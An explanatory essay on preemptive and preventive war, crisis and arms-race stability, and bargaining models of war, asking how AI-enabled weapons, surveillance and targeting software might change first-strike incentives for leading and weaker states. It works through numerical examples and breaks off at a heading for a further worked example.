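# Preemption by leading and weaker states: intelligent weapons, crisis stability and arms races

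## What preemption, crisis stability and intelligent weapons are

A state preempts when it attacks because it believes its enemy is about to attack. Strategists worked out the idea in detail during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other could destroy its nuclear forces before they could be launched. Most writing about surprise attack still uses the vocabulary of that period. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence to the sensors that find targets and the weapons that hit them, which raises the question of whether the state with the better technology or its weaker rival has more reason to strike first.

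Suppose two states quarrel over an island. The leading state, which has better military technology, has satellites and drones that can follow trucks on a road, and autonomous munitions that could hit those trucks within minutes. The weaker state has older missiles on mobile launchers. In the second week of the quarrel, it moves the launchers from their garages into the forest so that they will survive an attack. To the leading state's analysts, this looks much like preparation for a launch, so they send more drones over the forest. The weaker state's generals cannot tell whether the drones are there to watch the launchers or to target them. Neither government has decided on war, but both are now more afraid to wait, because by tomorrow the leading state may have lost track of the launchers, or the weaker state may have lost them to an attack.

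Fear of attack has already led states to put nuclear forces on alert or disperse them. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) recounts how China's defense minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In August 1978 the United States dispersed bombers after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast. Dispersal makes forces harder to destroy, but it can also signal a threat that leaders didn't intend, and it raises the odds of an accidental or unauthorized launch. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, also notes that routine military preparations can interfere with the diplomacy meant to prevent war.

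### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A state launches a preventive strike to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, even though it does not think the rival is about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. Preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, and they hope to gain the advantage of moving first. Preventers want a war soon because they expect a worse one later or expect to lose bargaining power as the rival grows. As a rough test, a preemptor that learned for certain that the enemy would not attack this year would call off its strike, while a preventer would attack anyway.

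The textbook case of preemption is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, as Egyptian divisions massed in the Sinai. Historians argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but the definition depends on what the attacker believed. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a clear case of prevention, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Germany's decision for war in 1914 is disputed. On one reading it was preemption, because the European armies rushed to mobilize for fear of being caught unready. Levy reads it as prevention, arguing that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilize first so that it would be blamed. If he is right, the order in which armies move is poor evidence of motive, because a state that wants a war can provoke its rival into moving first.

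Policy debates also blur the distinction. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, American officials and analysts in the 2000s confused preemption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is controversial. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than a "preventive war" because he can think of no war that this motive alone was sufficient to cause. In the island crisis, both motives could be present in the same cabinet. One minister might want to hit the launchers because they may fire tonight, and another because the weaker state will have tracking drones of its own in two years.

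### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and the second strike

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, illustrated its absence with a homeowner and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, so a temptation to shoot first that is too small to cause violence by itself can grow as each tries to anticipate the other.

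Acton's definition is narrower and concerns only nuclear weapons: a crisis is stable if neither side has, or perceives, an incentive to use them first out of fear that the other is about to. A state whose forces are safe may still strike if its leaders believe otherwise. Acton therefore distinguishes crisis stability from *first-strike stability*, which depends only on hardware, such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of the missiles aimed at them. Cold War analysts built mathematical models of the hardware but left out panic, bad advice and poor communication because they could not measure them. Safe hardware is necessary for a stable crisis but not sufficient. Acton also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, an attack on the forces the enemy would retaliate with.

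A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. States acquire one by burying missiles in concrete silos, moving them on trucks or hiding them in submarines. More accurate missiles and better surveillance weaken these protections. Arms-race stability means that one side's forces give the other no strong reason to build more.

Acton traces both crisis instability and arms-race instability to a state's fear that its weapons would not survive an attack. The difference is how quickly the state responds. It may fire its weapons within hours, disperse them within days, move existing weapons somewhere more useful over months, or build more over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev moved existing missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned of an American study of a first strike.

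Even if both kinds of instability come from vulnerability, the same forces often don't cure both. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the arithmetic. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. If the state owns 200, the enemy must destroy half of them, which takes about 200 shots. If it owns 400, the enemy must destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each missile, or about 800 in all. The last column below extends the example to two equal arsenals, where the attacker fires everything it has.

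| Missiles on each side | Shots needed to cut the victim to 100 | Victim's survivors if the attacker fires its whole arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | 100 |
| 400 | about 800 | 200 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | 400 |

Two states with 800 missiles each are therefore safer from surprise attack than two states with 200 each, but building up to 800 can feed an arms race. If one side goes to 400 while the other still has 200, it can fire two missiles at each of the rival's missiles and leave about 50, half of what the rival needs, so the rival has a strong reason to build. A treaty that held both sides to 150 would halt the building, but it could make a crisis more dangerous because either side could then cut the other to 75.

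Launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, also has mixed effects. It lets a state keep vulnerable missiles without buying more of them, and it should discourage an attacker, as the arms-control analyst Joshua Pollack (2017) observed. But it means that a false alarm can start a nuclear war.

### What counts as an intelligent weapon

Intelligent weapons include both weapons that use AI to find, select or engage targets and the AI-enabled surveillance and planning systems that direct them. A clear example is a munition that flies to an area, recognizes a tank and attacks it without a pilot's command. A drone that a soldier steers by video link throughout is not an intelligent weapon, but it becomes part of an intelligent system once software picks its targets.

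Intelligent systems that carry no explosives may matter more for surprise attack than those that do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes drones that watch mobile missile launchers, software that merges data from many sensors fast enough to track those launchers almost in real time, and seabed sensors that could detect submarines passing through chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The remaining category, decision support, includes software that spots a missile launch in sensor data, coordinates people and machines, or recommends a course of action to a commander who still makes the decision.

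Automation alone does not make a weapon intelligent. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, but it followed fixed rules. A warning system built with machine learning would learn from examples, and its quality would depend on them. Developers would have to use simulated nuclear attacks because there are too few real ones to train on. Hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons also fall outside the definition unless AI directs them, although the literature often groups them with intelligent weapons.

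Four properties of these weapons affect the choice to strike first. Speed is the one military officials advertise. Horowitz quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, on fighting at "machine speed", which means acting before the opponent has finished deciding. A state that expects to lose that quickly may loosen control of its own weapons in advance, by adopting launch on warning or by letting field commanders fire without permission. But fast software could also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to check whether the alarm is real.

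Reach means how far into the enemy's territory a force can see and strike, and for how long. Uncrewed aircraft that refuel in the air could stay up for weeks. Reach threatens a second-strike capability most directly, but Horowitz doubts that it will extend as far as some writers fear. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker has to track all of them at once, perhaps across a very large country, pass their positions to its missiles and hit them before they move. Size and battery power limit underwater vehicles, and communication through seawater is hard. Most of these obstacles are physical, so better software alone would not remove them, though Horowitz grants that the danger grows if batteries, communications and AI all improve faster than most experts expect.

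The third property is that fewer of the operator's own people die. A state that loses machines in a failed attack faces milder consequences at home than one that loses crews. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers have a further reason to prefer robots. This protection doesn't extend to the other side, however, and wars fought with drones can still cause heavy casualties. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, put Russian casualties in Ukraine at over one million, in a war where Ukraine has relied heavily on drones.

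All of this depends on the fourth property, data links, because sensors, software and weapons usually sit in different places and have to exchange data. An enemy can jam the links, corrupt the software's training data, or feed the sensors false pictures. Trinkunas and Lin mention the Hong Kong protesters who dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers in 2019. Some satellites and networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state could attack one only to blind the enemy's drones, and the enemy could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

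### Does strategic stability still apply?

Strategists usually group crisis stability and arms-race stability under the term *strategic stability*. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, defines it as a situation in which neither of two nuclear-armed adversaries has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. Governments use the term more loosely, sometimes to mean only the absence of war between nuclear states and sometimes to mean peaceful relations in general.

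In spring 2026 the *Texas National Security Review* published a set of essays on whether the idea still holds. The journal's editor, Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2026), notes in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* that it developed when two superpowers faced each other. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the old arms-control agreements have collapsed. Trinkunas and Lin add that non-nuclear weapons may become able to disable nuclear forces. An attacker might then bet that its victim would hesitate to answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one. They also doubt that leaders under time pressure calculate as carefully as the theory assumes. But they say the technology could favor the defender, since a state that can fool the enemy's sensors can protect its launchers.

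In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) questions whether the United States ever consistently wanted stability. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo that treated nuclear detonations as signals in a "war of nerve", meant to frighten the Soviet leadership into bargaining. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book on how arms control could make both sides safer. Gavin thinks that American policy took up both ideas and that they conflict. A state that promises to defend a distant ally may find some instability useful, because its threats depend on it.

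Horowitz expects militaries to trust new AI systems too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount, so the effect on stability would change as they gain experience. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces, so his model is only plausible.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The spread of nuclear weapons makes a two-player model less accurate, but Pollack still found it reasonable in 2017 to treat five pairs of rivals side by side. The United States and India complicate this because each belongs to more than one pair and may alarm one rival while arming against another. The evidence on hurried judgment undermines any assumption that leaders calculate well, but it is a weaker objection to Acton's definition, which already covers incentives that leaders only imagine. Acton also argued that defenders of crisis stability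 never said fear of attack was the main cause of war. They said that once relations have broken down for some other reason, no state should feel pressure to fire first, and that concern applies to nine states as well as to two.

Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed held that strategic stability by definition requires balance, and that the concept therefore could not apply directly to China and a much stronger United States.

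### Three ways of being weaker

A state can be weaker because it has fewer forces, because its technology is older, or because it is falling behind over time. It can be weaker in one of these ways but not another. Ukraine has fewer forces than Russia, but its sea drones and long-range strike drones are new, and Trinkunas and Lin write that it has effectively neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet. Russia sees itself as inferior to the United States in conventional arms but has a vast nuclear arsenal. Germany in 1914 was strong but in relative decline. Levy writes that its generals were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could not win a war against Russia and France together.

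Each kind of weakness creates a different worry. A state with few missiles fears a disarming strike, so it faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure to fire vulnerable weapons before an enemy destroys them, which can lead to preemption. A state with older sensors may have plenty of missiles but not know whether the enemy is tracking them. A state that is falling behind may be tempted by prevention even if it expects no attack, and it may still be the stronger side when it strikes. Levy notes that states rarely choose preventive war when they are already weaker than a rival that is pulling further ahead, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception.

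A state's relative power can decline gradually, in ways that show up in counts of soldiers, ships or factories. It can also decline suddenly, when a rival makes a large arms purchase or a technical breakthrough, and Levy warns that the usual statistical measures of national power miss these shifts. A sudden gain in a rival's ability to find hidden launchers would be an example, and the launchers' owner might learn of it late or only suspect it.

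## When an advantage from striking first makes peace unstable

Much of the danger in the island crisis arises because neither government knows what the other can see or what it intends. But two governments can fail to keep the peace even without this uncertainty. The political scientist James Fearon explained how in an argument that treats war as a failure of bargaining.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments fight when both sides know beforehand that war is expensive. If they could agree in advance on the result that the war would bring, each would get that result without the expense of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to war. Showing that one government expected to gain from fighting isn't enough, because its rival also had a reason to buy it off.

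Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, they can fight for it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives both more than $30, such as $35 and $65, leaves both better off than a fight. The splits that give each person between $30 and $70 make up the *bargaining range*. It exists because fighting would waste $40, which the two can share if they avoid it.

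To apply this to states, let the disputed good be worth 1, and let x be the share that state A holds in peace, so that B holds 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the costs of war are cA for A and cB for B. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer peace when x lies between p − cA and p + cB, a range of width cA + cB. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so two governments that care little about an island have high costs in this sense even if few soldiers would die for it.

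The argument assumes that the states can divide the prize, and that their leaders like a certain half of it at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Fearon thinks both assumptions are mild. States can pay each other or trade concessions on different issues, and he notes that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

### Two gunslingers

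Even a deal inside the range can fail if one side would gain by breaking it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than face a gunfight that might kill him. Neither can credibly promise to leave the other's back alone. In many other dealings, people keep their promises because a partner they cheat can punish them later, but a gunslinger shot dead can't retaliate. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain exists that both prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would have reason to break it.

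Schelling's homeowner and burglar shoot only out of fear, but Fearon's gunslinger would shoot even a rival he knew to be peaceful. Fearon calls the result preemptive war, although the attacker in his model does not have to expect an attack.

The model needs only one change to include this temptation. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps its chance if B attacks first. A prefers peace if its share x is worth more than attacking, which gives it pf − cA. If B attacks first, B wins with probability 1 − ps, so attacking is worth 1 − ps − cB to B, and B prefers peace if 1 − x is worth more than that. The second condition rearranges to x < ps + cB. A peaceful division that neither side wants to break must therefore satisfy

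pf − cA < x < ps + cB.

A first-strike advantage raises the bottom of this range and lowers the top. The range disappears when the bottom, pf − cA, exceeds the top, ps + cB, or equivalently when pf − ps exceeds cA + cB. At least one side is then better off attacking, whatever the division.

### Three versions of the island dispute

Suppose A, the leading state in the island crisis, now holds 60 percent of the value of the island and its waters (x = 0.60), and B is the weaker state. The last two columns below show what each side would gain by attacking first instead of keeping its share.

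| Case | pf | ps | cA | cB | Peaceful range for x | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moderate advantage | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2. A's costs fall | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.63 to 0.65 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| 3. Large advantage | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 | none | +0.05 | +0.03 |

In the first case, each side is considerably more likely to win if it moves first, yet peace holds because attacking would leave either side worse off. A would get 0.55 instead of the 0.60 it already has, and B would get 0.35 instead of 0.40.

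In the second case, A has replaced many of its pilots with drones, which cuts its expected cost of war by about half but doesn't change its odds of winning. Attacking is now worth 0.63 to A, so A gains by breaking the peace, while B's expected values are the same as before. B can remove A's incentive to attack with a small concession. If B raises A's share to 0.64, it keeps 0.36, which is slightly more than the 0.35 it could get by attacking and far more than the 0.15 it could expect if A attacked.

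No concession can prevent war in the third case. A needs at least 0.65 to stay peaceful and B needs at least 0.43, which add up to 1.08, but the prize is worth only 1. If B offers A more, B's own reason to attack grows. If both attack at once and A's chance of winning is about 0.60, A ends up with 0.45 and B with 0.25, and both would have done better if neither had attacked.

The first two cases have the same first-strike advantage, 0.20, but A has a reason to attack only in the second. We can't predict which side will attack from the advantage alone, because in this model it is the same for both sides. B loses whatever chance of winning A gains by moving first. The sides differ in how the present division compares with what each could expect from war. If the other numbers of the first case stayed the same, A would gain by attacking if it held only half of the island, and B would gain by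 attacking if A held 70 percent.

Suppose A's technology improves so much that it wins 90 percent of the wars it starts and 70 percent of those B starts, with costs of 0.15 on each side. The peaceful range for A's share of the island is now 0.75 to 0.85. If A holds 80 percent, neither side gains by attacking, even though A is much stronger. If A still holds only the 60 percent it had before, it has a strong reason to attack. But if A has used its strength to reduce B's share to 10 percent, B gains by attacking, because a 30 percent chance of winning the island is worth 15 percent of it after the costs of war.

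### Better odds, cheaper attacks and more extreme outcomes

Strategists often say that a weapon "favors the offense", which can mean several things. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon recalls an influential article in which Robert Jervis argued that competition grows fiercer when offensive operations become less costly and more effective. Fearon had already separated these two effects in his 1995 article and added a third. An offensive advantage may mean that a state is more likely to win if it attacks, that attacking costs it less than defending, or that wars end more often in total victory or total defeat, but only the first creates a commitment problem.

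Intelligent weapons could improve an attacker's odds by finding and hitting the enemy's forces before the enemy uses them. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, with AI tools helping to combine intelligence, prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. But planning software does not by itself create a first-strike advantage, because a state could also use it to answer an attack, which raises ps along with pf. The gap between them widens only if the first strike deprives the victim of the software or the sensors that supply its data.

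A force that depends on a few satellites and relay stations is easy to blind, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. Thousands of cheap drones scattered through a forest are harder to disable, provided they can fight without their data links. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to look for uses of AI that rely on mass, deception and cyber resilience, among other things. All three should help a force that is struck first. Whether AI raises or lowers the first-strike advantage therefore depends a good deal on what militaries buy and how they connect it.

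Writers on military robots discuss lower costs of attack more than any other effect. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects conflict to become more frequent where machines lower the cost of fighting. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* describes a dramatic fall in human, financial and political costs. The experts whom Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, warned that AI could lower the political costs of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation that uses a game model of two major powers in conflict over a third country, adds that autonomous weapons might increase the political benefits of fighting. Fearon counts costs relative to what a state could win, so a larger benefit is also a lower cost in his terms. The dissertation does not treat any of these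 effects as certain.

Fearon found that lowering the cost of attacking narrows the bargaining range but creates no commitment problem. If A's chance of winning is 0.60 whoever moves first, and attacking costs each side 0.15, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. If the cost falls to 0.07, the range is 0.53 to 0.67. The range stays open as long as attacking has some cost.

Even a moderate first-strike advantage can make peace unstable when the costs of attacking are low. Take the first case in the table again, with its first-strike advantage of 0.20, and let both sides' costs fall to 0.07. The costs now add up to 0.14, less than the advantage, so no peaceful division is stable. Neither side has become better at surprise attack, but the costs are no longer high enough to make one not worthwhile. Drones and targeting software seem more likely to undermine peace this way than through a huge increase in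 the first-strike advantage, since this way requires only two modest changes.

The costs may not fall that far. Gartzke argues that war has to hurt to settle anything, so an enemy who can no longer kill soldiers will look for other ways to inflict pain, including attacks on civilians. Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND list lower costs of aggression among six ways that AI could lead to war, but they think none of the six is likely to cause a major war, partly because of nuclear deterrence.

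In the model, the first-strike advantage can't exceed 1, because a state's chance of winning can't rise by more than that. If the costs of retaliation to each attacker would exceed the value of the whole prize, no improvement in the odds can close the bargaining range. A secure second-strike capability therefore protects the peace however fast or accurate the other side's weapons become. But the relevant costs are those each state would bear as the attacker, and a successful disarming strike would reduce them while raising the attacker's odds. If a state relies on mobile launchers, a rival that can track them is more likely to gain both advantages by striking first.

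Oddly, more extreme outcomes in war can widen the bargaining range. Suppose a state holds half of a region, and its leaders care more about surviving than about expanding. They value keeping that half at 0.8, total victory at 1 and total defeat at 0. If war has an 80 percent chance of stalemate and a 10 percent chance each of total victory and total defeat, it is worth 0.74 to them before costs. If new weapons raise the chances of victory and defeat to 40 percent each and cut the chance of stalemate to 20 percent, the average amount of territory is the same, but the value of war drops to 0.56. If both sides think this way, war becomes less attractive to both, and the bargaining range grows.

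This runs against the common view that war is more likely when conquest is easy, which Van Evera defends in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* with case studies of Europe and the United States since 1789 and of ancient China. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since "easy conquest" can mean better odds and lower costs as well as decisive results. A weapon that brought all three would make war more likely in some ways and less likely in others. Gartzke, however, expects automated wars to be less definitive, because he thinks a weaker state facing robots will avoid decisive battles and try to outlast its opponent. If so, intelligent weapons would lower the costs of war without making it more frightening, which is the worse combination in Fearon's terms.

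### Does the pure case ever occur?

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war in the way the third case suggests. Leaders would have to believe that one side would always want to attack, however they settled their disputes. He did not find this belief even among European leaders in July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of moving first. Their countries had been at peace with the same military technology before the crisis, and during it the military arguments for moving quickly came up late and competed with the political costs of attacking first. *Preemptive War*, a set of teaching notes from Game Theory 101, also concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war.

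A long peace is stronger evidence of stability with old weapons than with new ones. If the odds and costs of war have been the same for decades and no one has attacked, a stable bargain probably exists. A state that has just learned to track its rival's launchers has no such record. Its first months with the new system could be the first time that no stable bargain exists. The political cost of attacking first would still restrain it, and the peace would be in real danger only if the change were large and the government that made it understood it well.

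Fearon thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of peaceful settlements. This matters when the thing in dispute is hard to divide. Suppose that the island's geography allows only two workable borders, one giving A 50 percent of the value and the other 70 percent. If A's chance of winning is 0.60, costs are 0.15 and there is no first-strike advantage, the range is 0.45 to 0.75, which includes both borders. With the advantage of the first case, the range shrinks to 0.55 to 0.65, which includes neither. The two states could then fight over the island, even though the advantage alone is too small to rule out peace.

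Private information causes similar trouble. Governments know things about their forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. If diplomats' estimates of a fair division can miss the true middle by up to 0.10, every guess around 0.60 falls inside the wide range, but many fall outside the narrow one. Fearon wrote more cautiously that such problems may be harder to solve when the range is small.

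A first-strike advantage also gives governments a reason to keep their strengths secret. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had offered compromises, and a more worried Russia might have accepted one. But the Japanese could not explain why they thought they could win without revealing their plan. The leading state in the island crisis would face the same choice. If it told the weaker state that it could follow every launcher in the forest, it might win a concession, but the weaker state would move the launchers that night under better camouflage.

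Automation could also make resolve harder to judge. Gartzke argues that a government that risks only machines shows little willingness to suffer for its aims. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* takes nearly the opposite view of very unequal pairs of states, arguing that the stronger one can use such weapons to make credible threats without riskier signals, such as stationing troops where an attack would kill them. The disagreement is partly about what the weaker state doubts. If it doubts that the stronger state will act at all, cheap weapons make the threat more believable. If it doubts that the stronger state will keep fighting as losses mount, a display of robots won't reassure or frighten it much.

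### Powell's objection

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell, another political scientist, accepted Fearon's arithmetic but objected to how Fearon had classified the problem. Powell pointed out that even when the first-strike advantage is large, some bargains remain that both sides prefer to war, because war always wastes something. Two states could agree to draw lots for the island with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off because they would avoid the war's losses. But a large first-strike advantage eliminates the bargains that neither side would break, which Fearon had called the *de facto* range, and the states can't hold each other to the ones that remain.

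Powell's main claim is that a first-strike advantage is one instance of a more general mechanism. A state that chooses to keep talking instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first, and so shifts power toward the rival. In the third case, B can expect 0.05 if A strikes now and 0.43 if A waits and B strikes. Waiting thus adds 0.38 to B's prospects, while peace saves the two states only 0.30 in combined war costs. Bargaining breaks down because the shift is larger than the saving. In the first case, waiting shifts only 0.20 and peace still saves 0.30, so a peaceful bargain is possible.

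Powell also expresses the costs of war as the fraction d of the prize that fighting destroys. The stable range vanishes when (pf − ps)(1 − d) exceeds d. With a first-strike advantage of 0.20, peace cannot be sustained if war destroys less than about 17 percent of the prize's value. With an advantage of 0.38, the threshold rises to about 28 percent.

The same inequality applies to preventive war, where power shifts because a rival grows over years rather than because a government waits another night to attack. Powell treats preemptive and preventive war as versions of one problem. In both, the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power that no promise can offset. Levy's distinction between the motives is still useful, because a government that fears an attack tonight needs different reassurance from one that fears how strong its rival will be in a decade.

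Powell's third example is territory that is itself a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. It complicates the second case, where B kept the peace with a small concession that raised A's share to 0.64. Suppose the strip B gave up includes a hill where A can build a radar, and the radar raises A's chance of winning by 0.04 whoever attacks first. The range of shares for A that keeps the peace then moves up to between 0.67 and 0.69, so A has reason to demand more. Fearon showed in later work that this need not end in war. If each concession shifts the odds only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights. War requires a sudden shift in the odds, and Powell calculates that the shift has to be large. If war would destroy 15 percent of the prize, control of the hill would have to add about 18 points to A's chance of winning before B was sure to fight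 for it.

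## How unequal strength changes the gain from attack and the fear of attack

Fearon's calculation shows when a state would gain by attacking a rival it knew to be peaceful. It leaves out the fear of being attacked, which was the only source of danger between Schelling's homeowner and burglar. Schelling tried to construct a game in which calm, calculating players would end up attacking each other through a chain of guesses about each other's guesses, but in the simplest version they stayed peaceful.

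In a simple example, each player gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once, and −0.5 for staying peaceful while the other attacks. Each also has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both know this figure. Leaving aside its own chance of such an attack, a player can expect 0.7 from staying peaceful and 0.4 from attacking, so neither attacks on purpose. Each knows that the other can work this out, so mutual fear doesn't add to the original risk. If the chance of an irrational or accidental attack rises above 50 percent, attacking has the higher expected value, and both players, knowing this, attack. The danger of war therefore either stays at the level set by irrational and accidental attacks or jumps to certainty.

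That 50 percent is a player's *tolerance*, the highest chance of attack at which staying peaceful still pays. If one player has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other's tolerance is only 50 percent, the other attacks first, and both end up with 0. If the second player had been incapable of surprise, so that its attack was worth 0 instead of 0.5, its tolerance would have been 67 percent. It would have waited, and both could have expected more. Schelling's odd advice was that a state in this position should visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even pay for a better alarm system on the other side. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford it.

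Fear builds up by degrees if players respond to danger by becoming jumpier. A nervous homeowner is more likely to fire by mistake, which makes the burglar more nervous, which in turn makes the homeowner more nervous. Schelling found that the same pattern can arise without nervousness in states that rely on warning systems. An operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that feels threatened will accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of missing a real attack. Its rival then faces a higher chance of an attack launched in error, and so has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

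### The Hobbesian trap

In Schelling's model, each player knows how likely the other is to attack without cause. Governments usually have to guess at each other's motives, and that uncertainty is enough to make fear spread even among players who never panic. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) named this result after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that because a few people enjoy conquest, everyone else has to be aggressive to survive.

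In their game, two leaders choose at the same moment whether to attack. Each knows their own cost of attacking but only the range of the other's. Suppose each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A leader who attacks a peaceful rival gains 1 before subtracting that cost, and a leader who stays peaceful while the rival attacks loses 12. The 10 percent of possible leaders whose cost is below 1 will attack whatever the rival does.

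A leader with a cost of 2 would leave a peaceful rival alone. But if this leader waits, the 10 percent chance of meeting a born aggressor costs 1.2 on average, while attacking costs 1.1 on average (the cost of 2, less a 90 percent chance of gaining 1). So this leader attacks, as does every leader with a cost below 2.1. That makes 21 percent of leaders, which is enough to frighten those with slightly higher costs into attacking. The share who attack rises from 10 percent to 21, 33, 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100 percent, even though nine out of ten leaders would have been content with peace if they could have been sure of it.

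The spread stops early if a victim has less to lose. If the loss from staying peaceful under attack is 6 instead of 12, the share of leaders who attack rises from 10 percent to 15 and settles at 20. The spread would also stop if some leaders were so reluctant to attack that they never would, because the others would then have less to fear. In a later survey, *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) derive the same trap from an explicit first-strike advantage. When each side is uncertain enough about the other and no possible leader is that reluctant, war is certain even if genuine aggressors are extremely rare.

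The survey also covers ways to avoid attack. A state can decline to mobilize, which commits it not to attack for the time being. If aggressors are rare enough, the most peaceful leaders will take this risk, but when both sides mobilize, each sees the other's preparations as bad news and both attack. Talk can also help. The most peaceful leaders and the born aggressors both send friendly messages, while those in between talk tough, because they most want to learn what the rival will do so that they can match it. Two tough talkers then leave each other in peace, since each has shown that he isn't a born aggressor. An exchange of friendly messages is also reassuring, because the leaders most easily frightened into attacking don't send them. All this requires that attacking a peaceful rival be worth little. If it is worth a lot, aggressors are common and no message can be trusted.

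### Predatory and preemptive incentives

The basic trap has two equally strong players. To find out what happens when one is stronger, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate the motive of gain from the motive of fear. Four payoffs describe each side's prospects:

- F is what it gets if it attacks first.
- W is what it gets if both attack at once.
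- S is what it gets if the other side attacks first.
- V is what lasting peace is worth to it.

V is the sum of the benefits of peace over all future periods, with later periods counting for less. By assumption, F is larger than W and W is larger than S, so attacking is always better than sitting still under attack. The predatory incentive is F − V, the gain from attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive is W − S, the gain from attacking instead of waiting when the rival is attacking anyway.

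When both sides know all the payoffs exactly, peace can last if V is at least as large as each side's F. The preemptive incentive has no effect, because the chance of a surprise attack in a lasting peace is zero.

Under strategic risk, each side is unsure whether the other will stay peaceful. Chassang and Padro i Miquel create this uncertainty by letting the value of peace vary a little and having each government see it with a slight error that its rival can't observe. There is also some chance, however tiny, that peace is worth so little that a government would attack whatever its rival did. Each government stays peaceful when its estimate of the value of peace is above some cutoff.

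Consider two equal governments, one of which has an estimate exactly at the cutoff. Its rival's estimate is as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, so this government has to reckon with an even chance of attack. That remains true however small the errors are. Peace can last only if each side would accept a 50 percent chance of attack at the cutoff, which means that V − F has to exceed W − S. For two unequal sides, 1 and 2, the condition becomes

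(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

with V larger than both F₁ and F₂. If the inequality runs the other way, the only outcome that survives small errors is immediate war. Meeting the condition makes peace possible, though two governments that both expect war can still bring it about.

A side's tolerance is (V − F) / [(V − F) + (W − S)]. The product condition holds exactly when the two sides' tolerances add up to more than 100 percent, so one side can be fairly easy to frighten as long as the other is hard to frighten.

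### A worked example

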